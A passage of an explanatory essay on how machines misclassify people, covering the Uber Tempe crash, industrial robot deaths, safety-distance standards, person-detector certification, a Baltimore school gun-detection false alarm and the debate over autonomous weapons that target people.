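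The board listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to guard against their growing complacency, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It addressed the labelling failure in a separate finding instead, which said that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from software that could not correctly classify Herzberg or predict her path.

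Naming the operator makes sense for this crash, since Uber's design relied on her to handle this kind of emergency. But relying on her was a weak safeguard. The board concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. Uber also had reason to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, because its cars had driven that route some 50,000 times and its operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. For designers of driverless cars, the labelling failure matters more, because there would be no operator to compensate for it.

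Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. It also allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the pause, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to prevent it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because it tested many changes together, the result does not show how much keeping her previous positions would have helped on its own. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

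### Whether "unknown" is safer than a wrong label

The label "unknown" is clearly safer than "road", because software that labels an armchair unknown at least registers an obstacle. In Tempe the label "other" helped less, because the assumption that such objects stand still was just as wrong as the prediction that Herzberg would travel up the left lane.

The failure may have been worse 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software relabelled the woman "other" and planned to steer to the right of her. That would have been sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. A moment later the software labelled her a bicycle, which was wrong but more useful than "other" because it came with a correct prediction of the collision.

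An unknown label can help because it need not imply any particular goal, so designers can choose a more cautious assumption. For example, the software can assume that an unknown thing will keep moving as it has been. It can do this without a label, using only the thing's previous positions, and in Herzberg's case it would have predicted a path across the road.

This does not work for something that has just appeared or has not moved yet, such as the girl crouching over her snail. For these, a designer could assume that the thing might move as a person can. Suppose an unidentified lump is 3 metres from a car's lane and could reach it in t seconds. To be safe whenever the lump starts moving, the car must be able to stop in no more than the distance it would travel in that time. If it brakes at a deceleration a, then

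v² / (2a) ≤ vt, so v ≤ 2at

where v is the car's speed. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would need 2.1 seconds to reach the lane. At 7 m/s², with no delay, the car would be safe at any speed up to about 67 mph. A child running at 4 metres a second would need only 0.75 seconds, and the limit would fall to about 23 mph. On a 45 mph road, the choice between these two assumptions determines whether the car can ignore the lump or must slow to half its speed.

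Slowing for every such lump would cause many needless delays, and it could also be dangerous if the car braked sharply in traffic. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. (The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.)

The label "unknown" can also take protection away from a person. If a car leaves more room for cyclists than for unidentified objects, someone in an unusual wheelchair may be safer mislabeled as "bicycle" than labeled "unknown". Designers can prevent this by making the car give unknown things at least as much room as the most vulnerable category, and less only with good evidence that they are not people.

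None of this helps if the software rarely uses the label. Nekrasov and colleagues found that their baseline models tended to label strange objects as familiar ones with high confidence, and one of the thermal-video models almost never abstained when every available answer was wrong. In Tempe, though, the software's labels kept changing, which was a usable warning. A rule that slowed the car whenever something near its path kept switching labels could have applied 3.8 seconds before impact, with about 72 metres left. But data from one crash cannot show how often the rule would also have slowed the car unnecessarily, such as for a hedge.

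## People treated as objects

Uber's software had a category for pedestrians but never assigned Elaine Herzberg to it. Many factory robots have no category for people. Their sensors detect only whether there is something to pick up, so if a person triggers one, the robot treats them as it would a box.

### The man and the box of peppers

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot arm killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The arm lifted boxes of bell peppers and stacked them on pallets. The man worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one was working properly. The arm gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

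The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported the next day that, according to the police, the sensor had recognised the worker as a box. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, also attributed this explanation to the police. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* stated in its opening line, without attribution, that the robot had failed to tell him from a box of vegetables.

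By Thursday the police were giving a different account, which got much less attention. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), an unnamed officer said that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security video showed the man moving near it with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", because the machine was not sophisticated enough to do that. Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine.

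If the officer was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the arm went to collect it while a man was holding it. His account is thin evidence, since he spoke anonymously two days after the death and no official finding on the cause seems to have followed. But neither account suggests that the robot had a category for people.

### A sensor with two states

A similar death in Western Australia is much better documented. The Government of Western Australia's *Prosecution Details* describes a robot that stacked bags of fertiliser at a factory in Jandakot. At the loading station, a sensor sent a beam of light to a reflector, which returned it unless a bag was in the way. When the sensor stopped receiving the light, the robot's arm came to collect the bag.

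A person's arm or head can block a light sensor's beam just as an object can. On 18 August 2012, a colleague found the machine's operator kneeling at the loading station, with the robot's hand pressing his head and neck against the conveyor. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) states that the operator had accidentally activated a light sensor, which made the arm move. But the later court record treats the exact circumstances as unknown because he was working alone.

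This robot had only one possible label, so it would be odd to say that it mislabelled him. The distinction matters when engineers try to fix the machine. If a classifier has categories for both people and boxes and picks the wrong one, its developers can add training pictures or move the decision threshold. A light beam cannot be retrained, so engineers have to add a separate system that keeps people away from the arm or stops the arm when they come near.

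Household machines can have the same limitation. On 3 January 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in Changwon, South Korea, sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman who was asleep on the floor. According to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), two paramedics freed her, and she lost some hair but escaped serious injury. Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) reports that the machine ran for more than a minute after catching her hair. Crowe first called the machine a Roomba, then added a correction from iRobot, which makes the Roomba, saying that the machine was not one of its models.

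The vacuum cleaner probably treated her like anything else underneath it, although the word "attacked" suggests that it had selected her. Sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, so a head at floor level was a foreseeable hazard there. A motor that stops as soon as something tangles in it would have limited the harm, even if the machine could not detect people.

### Fences, light curtains and protective stops

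Factories have traditionally protected people from robots without classifying anything. A fence keeps everybody out, and an interlocked gate stops the robot when someone opens it. Where goods have to pass through the fence, engineers often cover the opening with a light curtain, a row of parallel beams that stops the robot if anything interrupts one of them. This kind of stop, called a protective stop, keeps the robot's place in its program so that work can resume once the area is clear.

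The fertiliser factory's light curtain worked on much the same principle as the sensor at its loading station, but breaking the curtain's beam stopped the robot arm, whereas breaking the loading station's beam started it. If a lamp in a light curtain burns out, the robot stops needlessly. If dirt blocks the beam at the loading station, the robot may come to collect a bag that is not there. Cleaning dirty sensors was one of the reasons staff went inside the fence.

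The factory had a fence about six feet high, an interlocked gate and a light curtain, but there were two ways round them. The factory had never installed one of the fence panels, which left a gap that a person could squeeze through sideways. It had also replaced a fixed panel with a gate that had no interlock, to make it easier to remove pallets with broken bags. On the day of the death, someone had wired this second gate open. Closing the gap afterwards cost an estimated $800, and the interlock, along with other safety work, cost $2,780. The court fined the company $100,000.

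The people most at risk are often those whose work takes them inside the fence. The Goseong victim was checking the robot, and CBS News mentions another worker who was seriously injured by a robot he was examining at a car-parts factory in Gunsan in March 2023. South Korean accident statistics list 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths, and in 53 per cent of cases the machine had caught or pinched someone. The fertiliser robot's manual required workers to stop the robot, switch it off with the key and pocket the key before going in.

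A light curtain stops a robot when a person breaks its beams, but a pallet leaving the fenced area breaks them too. Factories therefore commonly use extra sensors to switch the curtain off for a few seconds while a pallet passes, which engineers call muting. This is a crude way to tell pallets from people, and someone who walks through close beside a pallet may get in without stopping the robot.

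### Calculating a safe distance

Fences take up space and keep workers from sharing tasks with a robot. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a calculated minimum distance. Sensors continuously measure how far the nearest person is from the robot, and the control system slows or stops the robot before the person gets closer than that minimum.

The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people:

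S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zd + Zr

S is the protective separation distance. The specification builds on a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second for the person. Suppose an arm is moving towards someone at 1 metre a second, and its control system needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake steadily to a halt. (Apart from the walking speed, the numbers are invented.)

| Term | What it allows for | Calculation | Distance |
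|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person walking until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
| Sᵣ | The robot moving before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Sₛ | The robot moving while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 m |
| C | A body part reaching past the point where the sensor registers it | Assumed | 0.85 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.10 m |
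| Zr | Error in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
| S | Total | | 2.10 m |

The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the person is still 2.1 metres away. The largest term is C, the arm's length that the designer has to add because a laser scanner at shin height detects legs but not an outstretched arm. If the robot has already slowed to 0.25 metres a second and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.1 seconds and the distance shrinks to about 1.36 metres, so such systems usually slow the robot in stages as someone approaches.

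None of the terms depends on how the object is classified. The sensor has to detect that something is there and measure where it is, so the robot can stop for a trolley just as well as for a person.

IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that the content of ISO/TS 15066 has moved into ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the main industrial robot standard that covers complete applications and work areas. On its website, ISO (2025), the international standards body, still describes the older specification as a complement to the new standard, which excludes places open to the public.

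### The argument against relying on recognition

Many safety engineers would go further and keep classification out of the safety system altogether. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any person detector misses some people, especially in poses and clothes that its training pictures lack.
2. A powerful machine that misses someone can kill them.
3. Nobody can list all those poses and clothes in advance, so testing cannot show that the remaining misses are rare enough.
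4. Engineers can protect people without classifying them, by keeping everyone out or by stopping for anything that comes near.
5. Safety should therefore never depend on a machine recognising a person.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since even the best detectors in the pedestrian tests missed many children. The second is true of a palletiser but not of a machine too weak to hurt anyone. The third is probably right for now, though fences also fail in unforeseen ways. Most disagreement is about the fourth.

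Some machines have to touch things while people are close by, and a care robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch the person, so these machines cannot stop for everything within reach. The 2025 standard also allows power and force limiting, in which the robot moves so gently that contact should not injure anybody. This doesn't require the robot to recognize people either, so it supports the argument's conclusion. However, a robot this gentle may be too weak or slow to stack heavy crates, and limiting its force does little to prevent injury if it is holding a knife.

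Mobile robots in crowds are a harder case. A circle of radius 2.1 metres covers about 14 square metres. In a shopping mall with one person for every 4 square metres, it would usually contain three or four people, and a robot that stopped for all of them would hardly ever move. At the slower speed, the circle would still cover nearly 6 square metres and usually contain somebody. Because such a robot can't be guaranteed to stop before someone reaches it, its designers have to make it light and slow enough for a collision to be harmless, or have it predict where people are going, which usually requires classifying them.

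Frequent stops can also undermine the safeguards. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a death at an American water-bottling plant that used driverless forklifts. Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the forklifts' sensors. A sensor that responds to any object also responds to rubbish, which someone may then have to approach the machine to clear. Staff who lose time to such stops have a reason to look for ways to avoid them, much as the fertiliser factory put in a gate for convenience. A robot that stopped only for people might therefore be safer in practice than one with stricter protection that staff switch off.

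So "never" is too strong for robots that cannot work behind a fence. But these objections do not show that a person detector is good enough to be a worker's only protection from a powerful robot arm.

### What certifying a person detector would take

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer IKS institute try to work out what would need to be proven about a person detector. They consider a robot arm in a production hall where people and driverless vehicles move about. The arm should stop for people but keep working when a vehicle passes, so the software has to tell the two apart.

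The researchers tested detection software on 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897 of them, or 25 per cent. They had deliberately included difficult cases, so the miss rate in an ordinary factory would probably be lower. Their safety target was Performance Level b, the second lowest of five, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

They then calculated what would happen if the system combined several consecutive images and missed a person only when it missed them in every one. For nine images, the chance is

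0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004

which is below the target figure of 0.00001. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the errors are independent, and their own examples show why they would not be. One is a person bending down to tie a shoe, and another is a person carrying a box that hides most of their body. Both will look much the same in nine consecutive images. If the software can never detect one person in a thousand, combining images will not bring the miss rate below one in a thousand.

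The calculation also compares a chance per group of nine images with a rate per hour. Even if the errors were independent, a robot that relied on this detector alone would exceed the target if people approached it more than about twice an hour. By the same method, just eleven images would bring the figure below one in a million, the limit for Performance Level d. The previous robot standard often required that level for every safety function, according to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*. But two extra images of the same cardboard box are very unlikely to make a detector several times safer.

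Waiting for more images would also increase the separation distance. At an assumed 10 images a second, nine images take 0.9 seconds, and a designer has to allow for the robot detecting the person only in the last one. If the person and the robot are approaching each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second, that delay adds 2.34 metres, increasing the distance in the earlier example from 2.1 metres to more than 4.4.

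Like the person with the box in the example, the man in Goseong was reportedly carrying a box, so a learned person detector might have missed him.

The team's remedies include three ceiling cameras with different views and an ordinary motion-detection program that can respond when the learned software misses someone. The motion detector doesn't need to recognize a human outline, but it may miss a person who is crouching still. The arm could instead stop for everything except a vehicle it has positively identified. A factory has only a few models of vehicle and can fit them with markers or radio tags, and failing to identify one would only cause a needless stop. Someone walking beside a vehicle would still need separate protection.

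When Kurzidem and colleagues wrote, no established route to certification existed. Existing machinery standards require AI to meet the same safety requirements as conventional software but give little guidance on how to show this. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety systems generally, was still in development. The team therefore borrowed a procedure from ISO/PAS 8800, which is for road vehicles. Developers first specify the conditions in which the detector must work, such as the lighting, walking speeds and objects people may carry. They then collect data covering those conditions, measure the misses, look for systematic causes and repeat the process until the evidence supports a safety case.

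In *Monitoring RAS operation*, earlier guidance from the University of York, Wang, Wang and colleagues mounted a camera above a collaborative robot and trained a neural network to draw boxes around the robot and its operator. The system classed the situation as potentially dangerous when the boxes began to overlap, and as dangerous when the overlap exceeded 10 pixels. They call this "rather conservative", but it does not allow for how far the robot or operator would move before the robot stopped. They did allow for errors in measured position by enlarging the boxes by up to 15 centimetres.

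The system also discarded every detection with a confidence below 80 per cent. An operator detected with 79 per cent confidence would be left out of the safety calculation unless another image gave a higher score. The guidance warns that the method is "not yet certified for industrial use" and should not be a robot's only safety system.

### Humanoid robots

A protective stop works well for an arm bolted to the floor, which can hold its position. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so one that loses power mid-step may fall on the person it stopped to protect. Its designers need to decide how it should stop safely, as well as when.

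When ISO proposed ISO 25785-1, a new standard for such machines, it explained that its industrial robot standard did not address the risks of moving about, its driverless truck standard excluded self-balancing robots, and its personal-care robot standard did not cover industrial settings. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, writes that the new standard was published in May 2025, but this seems to be a mistake, since ISO still listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before the middle of 2028.

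People can already buy humanoid robots. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, puts the price of one at $14,000 and complains that it comes with no safety certification or standard test. The new standard would not fix this for most private buyers, because it covers only industrial workplaces and would not apply, for example, to a humanoid doing martial arts in front of children at an amusement park.

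## People treated as threats

The fertiliser robot in Jandakot moved its arm whenever something blocked a beam of light. An anti-personnel landmine is about as simple. It explodes when something presses on it hard enough, whether that is a soldier, a child or a cow. Unlike the robot's designers, the mine's designers intended people to trigger it, so they chose a pressure that people produce.

Conditions like this make up a target profile, the set of sensed conditions that makes a weapon treat something as a target. A profile can be a single number, such as a weight, or a long list that includes heat, shape, speed, position and time of day. Whoever sets up such a weapon usually wants to attack threats, but no sensor can measure whether someone is a threat. The designer instead picks conditions that threatening people tend to meet, and the weapon's software checks only those.

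Treating anything that meets set conditions as a threat does little damage when almost everything that meets them is one. Warships carry automatic guns to shoot down missiles, and very few harmless things fly straight at a ship, just above the waves, faster than sound. Meeting the conditions is a much weaker sign of a threat when the target is a person.

### The sentry gun on the Korean border

In 2003 the South Korean government began funding a robot to take over guard duty along the Demilitarized Zone, the 250-kilometre strip that separates the country from North Korea. Samsung Techwin (now Hanwha Aerospace) and Korea University led the work and had prototypes by 2006. The robot, called the SGR-A1, is a machine gun on a stand, about as tall as a seven-year-old, and costs roughly $200,000. It detects people by heat and motion, up to 4 kilometres away by day and 2 at night, and follows them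 with the help of a laser rangefinder.

When somebody comes close, the gun prompts them for an access code through a loudspeaker and checks the answer with voice-recognition software. If the person doesn't give the correct code within a short time, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons. An operator can override it or talk to the person through the loudspeaker.

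The designers built all this on the presumption that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy. As published descriptions have it, the target profile comes to something like "warm, moving, inside the zone, and no valid code". Very different people can meet it:

| Person in the zone | Warm and moving | Gives the code | Fits the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the North | Yes | No | Yes |
| Northern soldier trying to defect | Yes | No | Yes |
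| South Korean soldier who has forgotten the code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacker who has learned the code | Yes | Yes | No |

The code improves on heat and motion alone because it gives a friendly soldier a way to identify himself. But it tests whether someone knows a word, not whether they are dangerous. They also have to hear the challenge, understand it and answer clearly, possibly while out of breath and facing a machine gun. Adding a rule for raised arms would help people who can raise them, but not a wounded man or a woman carrying a child.

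This presumption has some basis. The zone is among the most heavily guarded places on earth, and hardly anyone strays into it by accident, although civilians do live in one village on its southern side. It is still a judgement made by the people who drew the boundary. American gunners relied on a similar presumption, and a far worse sensor, when they shelled a spot because of a high reading from the people sniffer.

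Sources disagree on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a manual mode, in which a soldier fires, and a fully automatic mode, in which the robot fires. Several news outlets later repeated this. But in 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

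Both statements could be true if the company built an automatic mode but disabled it or left it out of the guns it delivered. The project is classified, and nobody outside it seems to know even how many guns the army installed. Engineers distinguish a weapon that must wait for a person's command (a human "in the loop") from one that fires unless a person intervenes (a human "on the loop"). The difference matters a great deal to someone standing in front of the gun, but the two types look identical from outside, and a software change could turn one into the other.

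### Ten armed people in ten thousand

Suppose a sentry system watches a border crossing that 10,000 people use, ten of whom carry hidden weapons. It detects 95 per cent of the armed people and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, which would be a very good result for some of the detectors described earlier. (The figures are invented.) The share of alarms that are correct is

(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990) = 9.5 / 209.3 ≈ 4.5%

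So the system raises about 209 alarms, and some 200 of them concern people who carry no weapon.

Better detection of armed people would barely raise the share of correct alarms. Even if the system detected all ten armed people, only 4.8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. Raising the decision threshold would lower that rate, but the system would then miss more of the ten armed people.

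A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were completely independent, about 69 per cent of the people both sensors flagged would be armed. Such independence is hard to achieve, though. A man with a long-handled spade on his shoulder may look like a man with a rifle in both colour and thermal images.

The risk of a false alarm also adds up for people who live nearby. Someone who crosses every day for a month, with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one, again assuming independent errors. In practice, most commuters might never trigger the system, while the man with the spade would trigger it nearly every morning.

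Two hundred false alarms are a nuisance if each one only makes a guard look up, but they are 200 shootings if the system fires automatically. Many systems therefore have a person review alarms before any response, and a school district in Maryland provides an unusually well-documented example of how this works in practice.

### The bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He finished a bag of Doritos and put it in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers were pointing guns at him, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Omnilert's software, which searches images from the schools' security cameras for guns, had flagged him.

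The state's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the crisp packet, The Baltimore Banner reported. His hand was near his hip or pocket, with something sticking out slightly beyond the fingers. People hold handguns roughly this way, but also phones, keys and snacks.

Omnilert's staff reviewed the image, agreed with the software and forwarded the alert with a short video and the camera's location. Allen said the picture police showed him looked like a bag of crisps. A company spokesman told the newspaper that it still looked like a gun to most people, and blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it.

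According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 pm. By 7:06 the next reviewers, two school safety managers and a police representative, had correctly cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

The principal had opened the alert on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The inspector general found that zooming in could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the original alert, and any one of them could restart the process, as one did.

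CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that Superintendent Myriam Rogers had defended the system by saying that it flags certain features and "humans have to verify them". Humans reviewed the alert twice and reached opposite conclusions. The first review was useful, since the school district's reviewers cancelled the false alarm in about two minutes. It failed because the cancellation did not bind anyone who handled the alert afterward.

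On 17 November 2026 Allen and three friends sued the company, the county, the school board and several officials. *Omnilert*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the four, says officers ordered them all to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says police detained all four but searched only one. In both accounts, the software had flagged only Allen. The officers treated the other three as possible threats because they were with him. The suit also claims that the officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims.

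The suit alleges that more than 99 per cent of such alerts were false positives, but the inspector general's findings were narrower, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of what the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, about 400 of every 10,000 flags reached the schools and fewer than four led to a police call. Some of the alerts that did not require a call showed replica weapons or objects worth a second look, so not all of them were software errors.

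A lawyer for the students says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so if the lawyer is right, each camera produces a false alarm about once every two years on average. That would be a very low rate for a single camera, but with 12 false alarms a day across the county, there are still 12 daily opportunities for somebody to miss a cancellation.

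According to the suit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that Allen had a gun. If such scores were accurate, nine in ten alerts at that level would involve guns. That is hard to reconcile with police being needed for fewer than one alert in a hundred, although the other alerts' scores are not public and most may have been lower. A principal who reads "90 per cent" cannot easily tell how rare guns are among the software's alerts.

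Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold when a false alarm takes only a few seconds of somebody's attention, but a much weaker one when the alarm may send armed officers towards teenagers. A low threshold also doesn't guarantee that the software finds every gun. A student hurt in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, in which a 16-year-old girl died, is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

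Allen is black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. That does not rule out bias, because a detector can make more errors for one group without any category for race, for instance if dark clothing or skin gives less contrast with a dark object in the hand. Only a comparison of error rates between groups could show whether this detector does so, and none seems to be public. Such a comparison would not show whether race affected the principal's or the officers' decisions.

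### The case against weapons that select people

The school system could only raise an alert. Some governments and campaigners want to ban weapons that would fire at a person when similar conditions are met. Their legal argument begins with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded or sick to fight, and forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

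Whether a person has this protection depends on their status and conduct. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his goats is a civilian, and a cook in the enemy's army generally is not. A soldier can gain protection in a second by dropping his weapon and putting up his hands. Some of these facts are visible, such as a uniform, but others depend on earlier events or the person's intentions.

Sensors register only outward signs. A thermal camera produces much the same image of a wounded man lying in a ditch as of a sniper lying there, and a radar that measures breathing shows that both are alive. A target profile built from such signs will therefore include some people the law protects. Since attackers must distinguish lawful targets from everyone else, opponents conclude that nobody should use weapons that select people this way.

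Soldiers, like cameras, can detect only outward signs of a stranger's status or intentions. But soldiers can also ask a question, wait, notice that the "fighter" is limping towards a field hospital, and draw on a lifetime of knowing how frightened people behave. Sensors' inability to detect intentions is therefore not enough to support the argument, which also depends on the claim that software is worse than people at inferring intentions in battle. That claim is very plausible at present, but better software could in principle make it false.

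In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. The ICRC proposes banning any autonomous weapon that responds to the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Most of that wording comes from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ban would cover a sentry gun that fires by itself, however accurately it classified people, because the ban depends on what the target profile describes, not on how well the sensors work.

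The sensors and software do make mistakes. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* summarises a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on how bad data causes errors in such systems. In one example, a video from October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrates an algorithm that he says can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software also marks a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. This single demonstration gives no error rate, but the company presumably chose footage it thought would impress viewers.

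Errors that testing misses are more worrying than those it reveals. Soldiers who know that a camera tends to confuse trees with people can watch for that mistake. But if testing never showed that an infrared sensor can mistake a cluster of radiators for a group of people, they have no reason to doubt the sensor. Opponents can also cause errors on purpose. Two Marines got past a robot with a cardboard box, and researchers made one recognition program label an apple an iPod by sticking a piece of paper with "iPod" on it to the fruit.

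Holland Michel also raises a problem of responsibility. If a weapon fails in a way that no existing test could have revealed, it is unclear what the commander or the engineer should have done differently, and so what either is to blame for. This makes it hard to apply the principle that a human must always answer for what a weapon does.

Another objection is moral and does not depend on error rates. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes these weapons as effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. On this view, something is wrong even when the weapon kills a lawful target, because nobody considered that person before killing him. Artillery complicates the objection, since gunners also kill people they have never seen. Defenders of the objection can answer that the gunners' commander at least decided to attack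 that place at that moment, whereas someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know who it will strike, or when. The size of this difference depends on how long the weapon runs and how wide an area it covers.

The ICRC is concerned about police use of autonomous weapons too. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort. A target profile such as "warm, moving and inside the fence" doesn't show whether force is necessary.

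### Ronald Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case on the other side. He starts from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting a civilian or damaging property, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. People in battle are frightened, exhausted and sometimes vengeful. They also tend to fit new information to their expectations, so a crew expecting an attack may mistake something harmless for the attacker.

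Arkin argues that a robot need not have any of these weaknesses. Because it has no life to protect, its designers can make it hold its fire when a soldier would shoot first to be safe. It could approach someone it had not identified, even at the risk of being shot. It could combine readings from many sensors faster than a person can, and record what it and the soldiers around it did, which might discourage crimes. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the orders in force, and blocks any that would violate them.

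His standard is that such robots should do better than human soldiers in narrow tasks, such as finding snipers or clearing buildings. He does not claim that they would be perfect or that anyone has built them yet, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet that standard. He thinks a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if they eventually met it.

This argument is serious because the opponents' legal case rests largely on risk to civilians, and a machine that made fewer mistakes would reduce that risk. But nobody has demonstrated such a machine. The governor can apply a rule against shooting the wounded only if the classifier has already done the harder task of identifying who is wounded. There seem to be no published error rates for weapons that select people, so they can't be compared with the soldiers in the survey.

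Much of the restraint that Arkin wants comes from having nobody at risk, and a remotely controlled robot has that advantage too. Its operator, in a bunker miles away, can wait and look again. So his point about self-preservation supports using robots instead of exposed soldiers, but it does not show that software should choose the targets. A full case for autonomy would have to show that software is faster, less emotional or more accurate than a remote operator, or that it can keep working when jamming cuts the radio link.

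The ICRC replies that people who promote new weapons often call them more humane and precise, while today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This is a fair warning about promoters' claims, but it is weak evidence about the effects of autonomous weapons, which the ICRC does not separate from those of other weapons. The number of civilian deaths also depends on what commanders choose to bomb.

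### Limits on place, time and target

Another option is to allow some autonomous weapons but restrict where, for how long and against what an army may use them. The ICRC wants to ban those that target people directly or behave unpredictably, and to restrict all others.

Limits on place and time work mainly by changing the base rate, which here is the share of people present who are armed. If the ten armed people were among 100 who entered a closed military area, instead of 10,000 at a public crossing, the same system would raise 9.5 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones, so 84 per cent would be right. About one alarm in six would still be wrong, and even a correct alarm would not mean that the law allows an attack, since some of the ten might be trying to surrender. The figure also holds only while the area stays closed. If a nearby village comes under fire and its people flee through a gap in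 the fence, the base rate falls sharply within minutes while the weapon's settings stay the same. A short time limit helps because it forces someone to check the conditions again.

The ICRC would limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets because of how an army uses them, and stop being lawful targets when that use ends. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus has the same shape throughout. A tank remains a military objective, so a profile that describes one is less likely to go out of date.

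A weapon aimed at a tank can also kill the people inside it. The rule permits this and is meant to prevent attacks on people or objects that the law protects. It also depends on the classifier. Holland Michel warns that if a weapon meant only for machines works from incomplete data and ends up attacking people, "you're back to square one".

The Korean border is fenced, marked and nearly empty, so limits on where a weapon may operate could hardly work better anywhere else. Someone who thinks such limits are enough might accept an autonomous SGR-A1 there, but the ICRC would not, because the weapon's target profile describes people.

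### What is known from current wars

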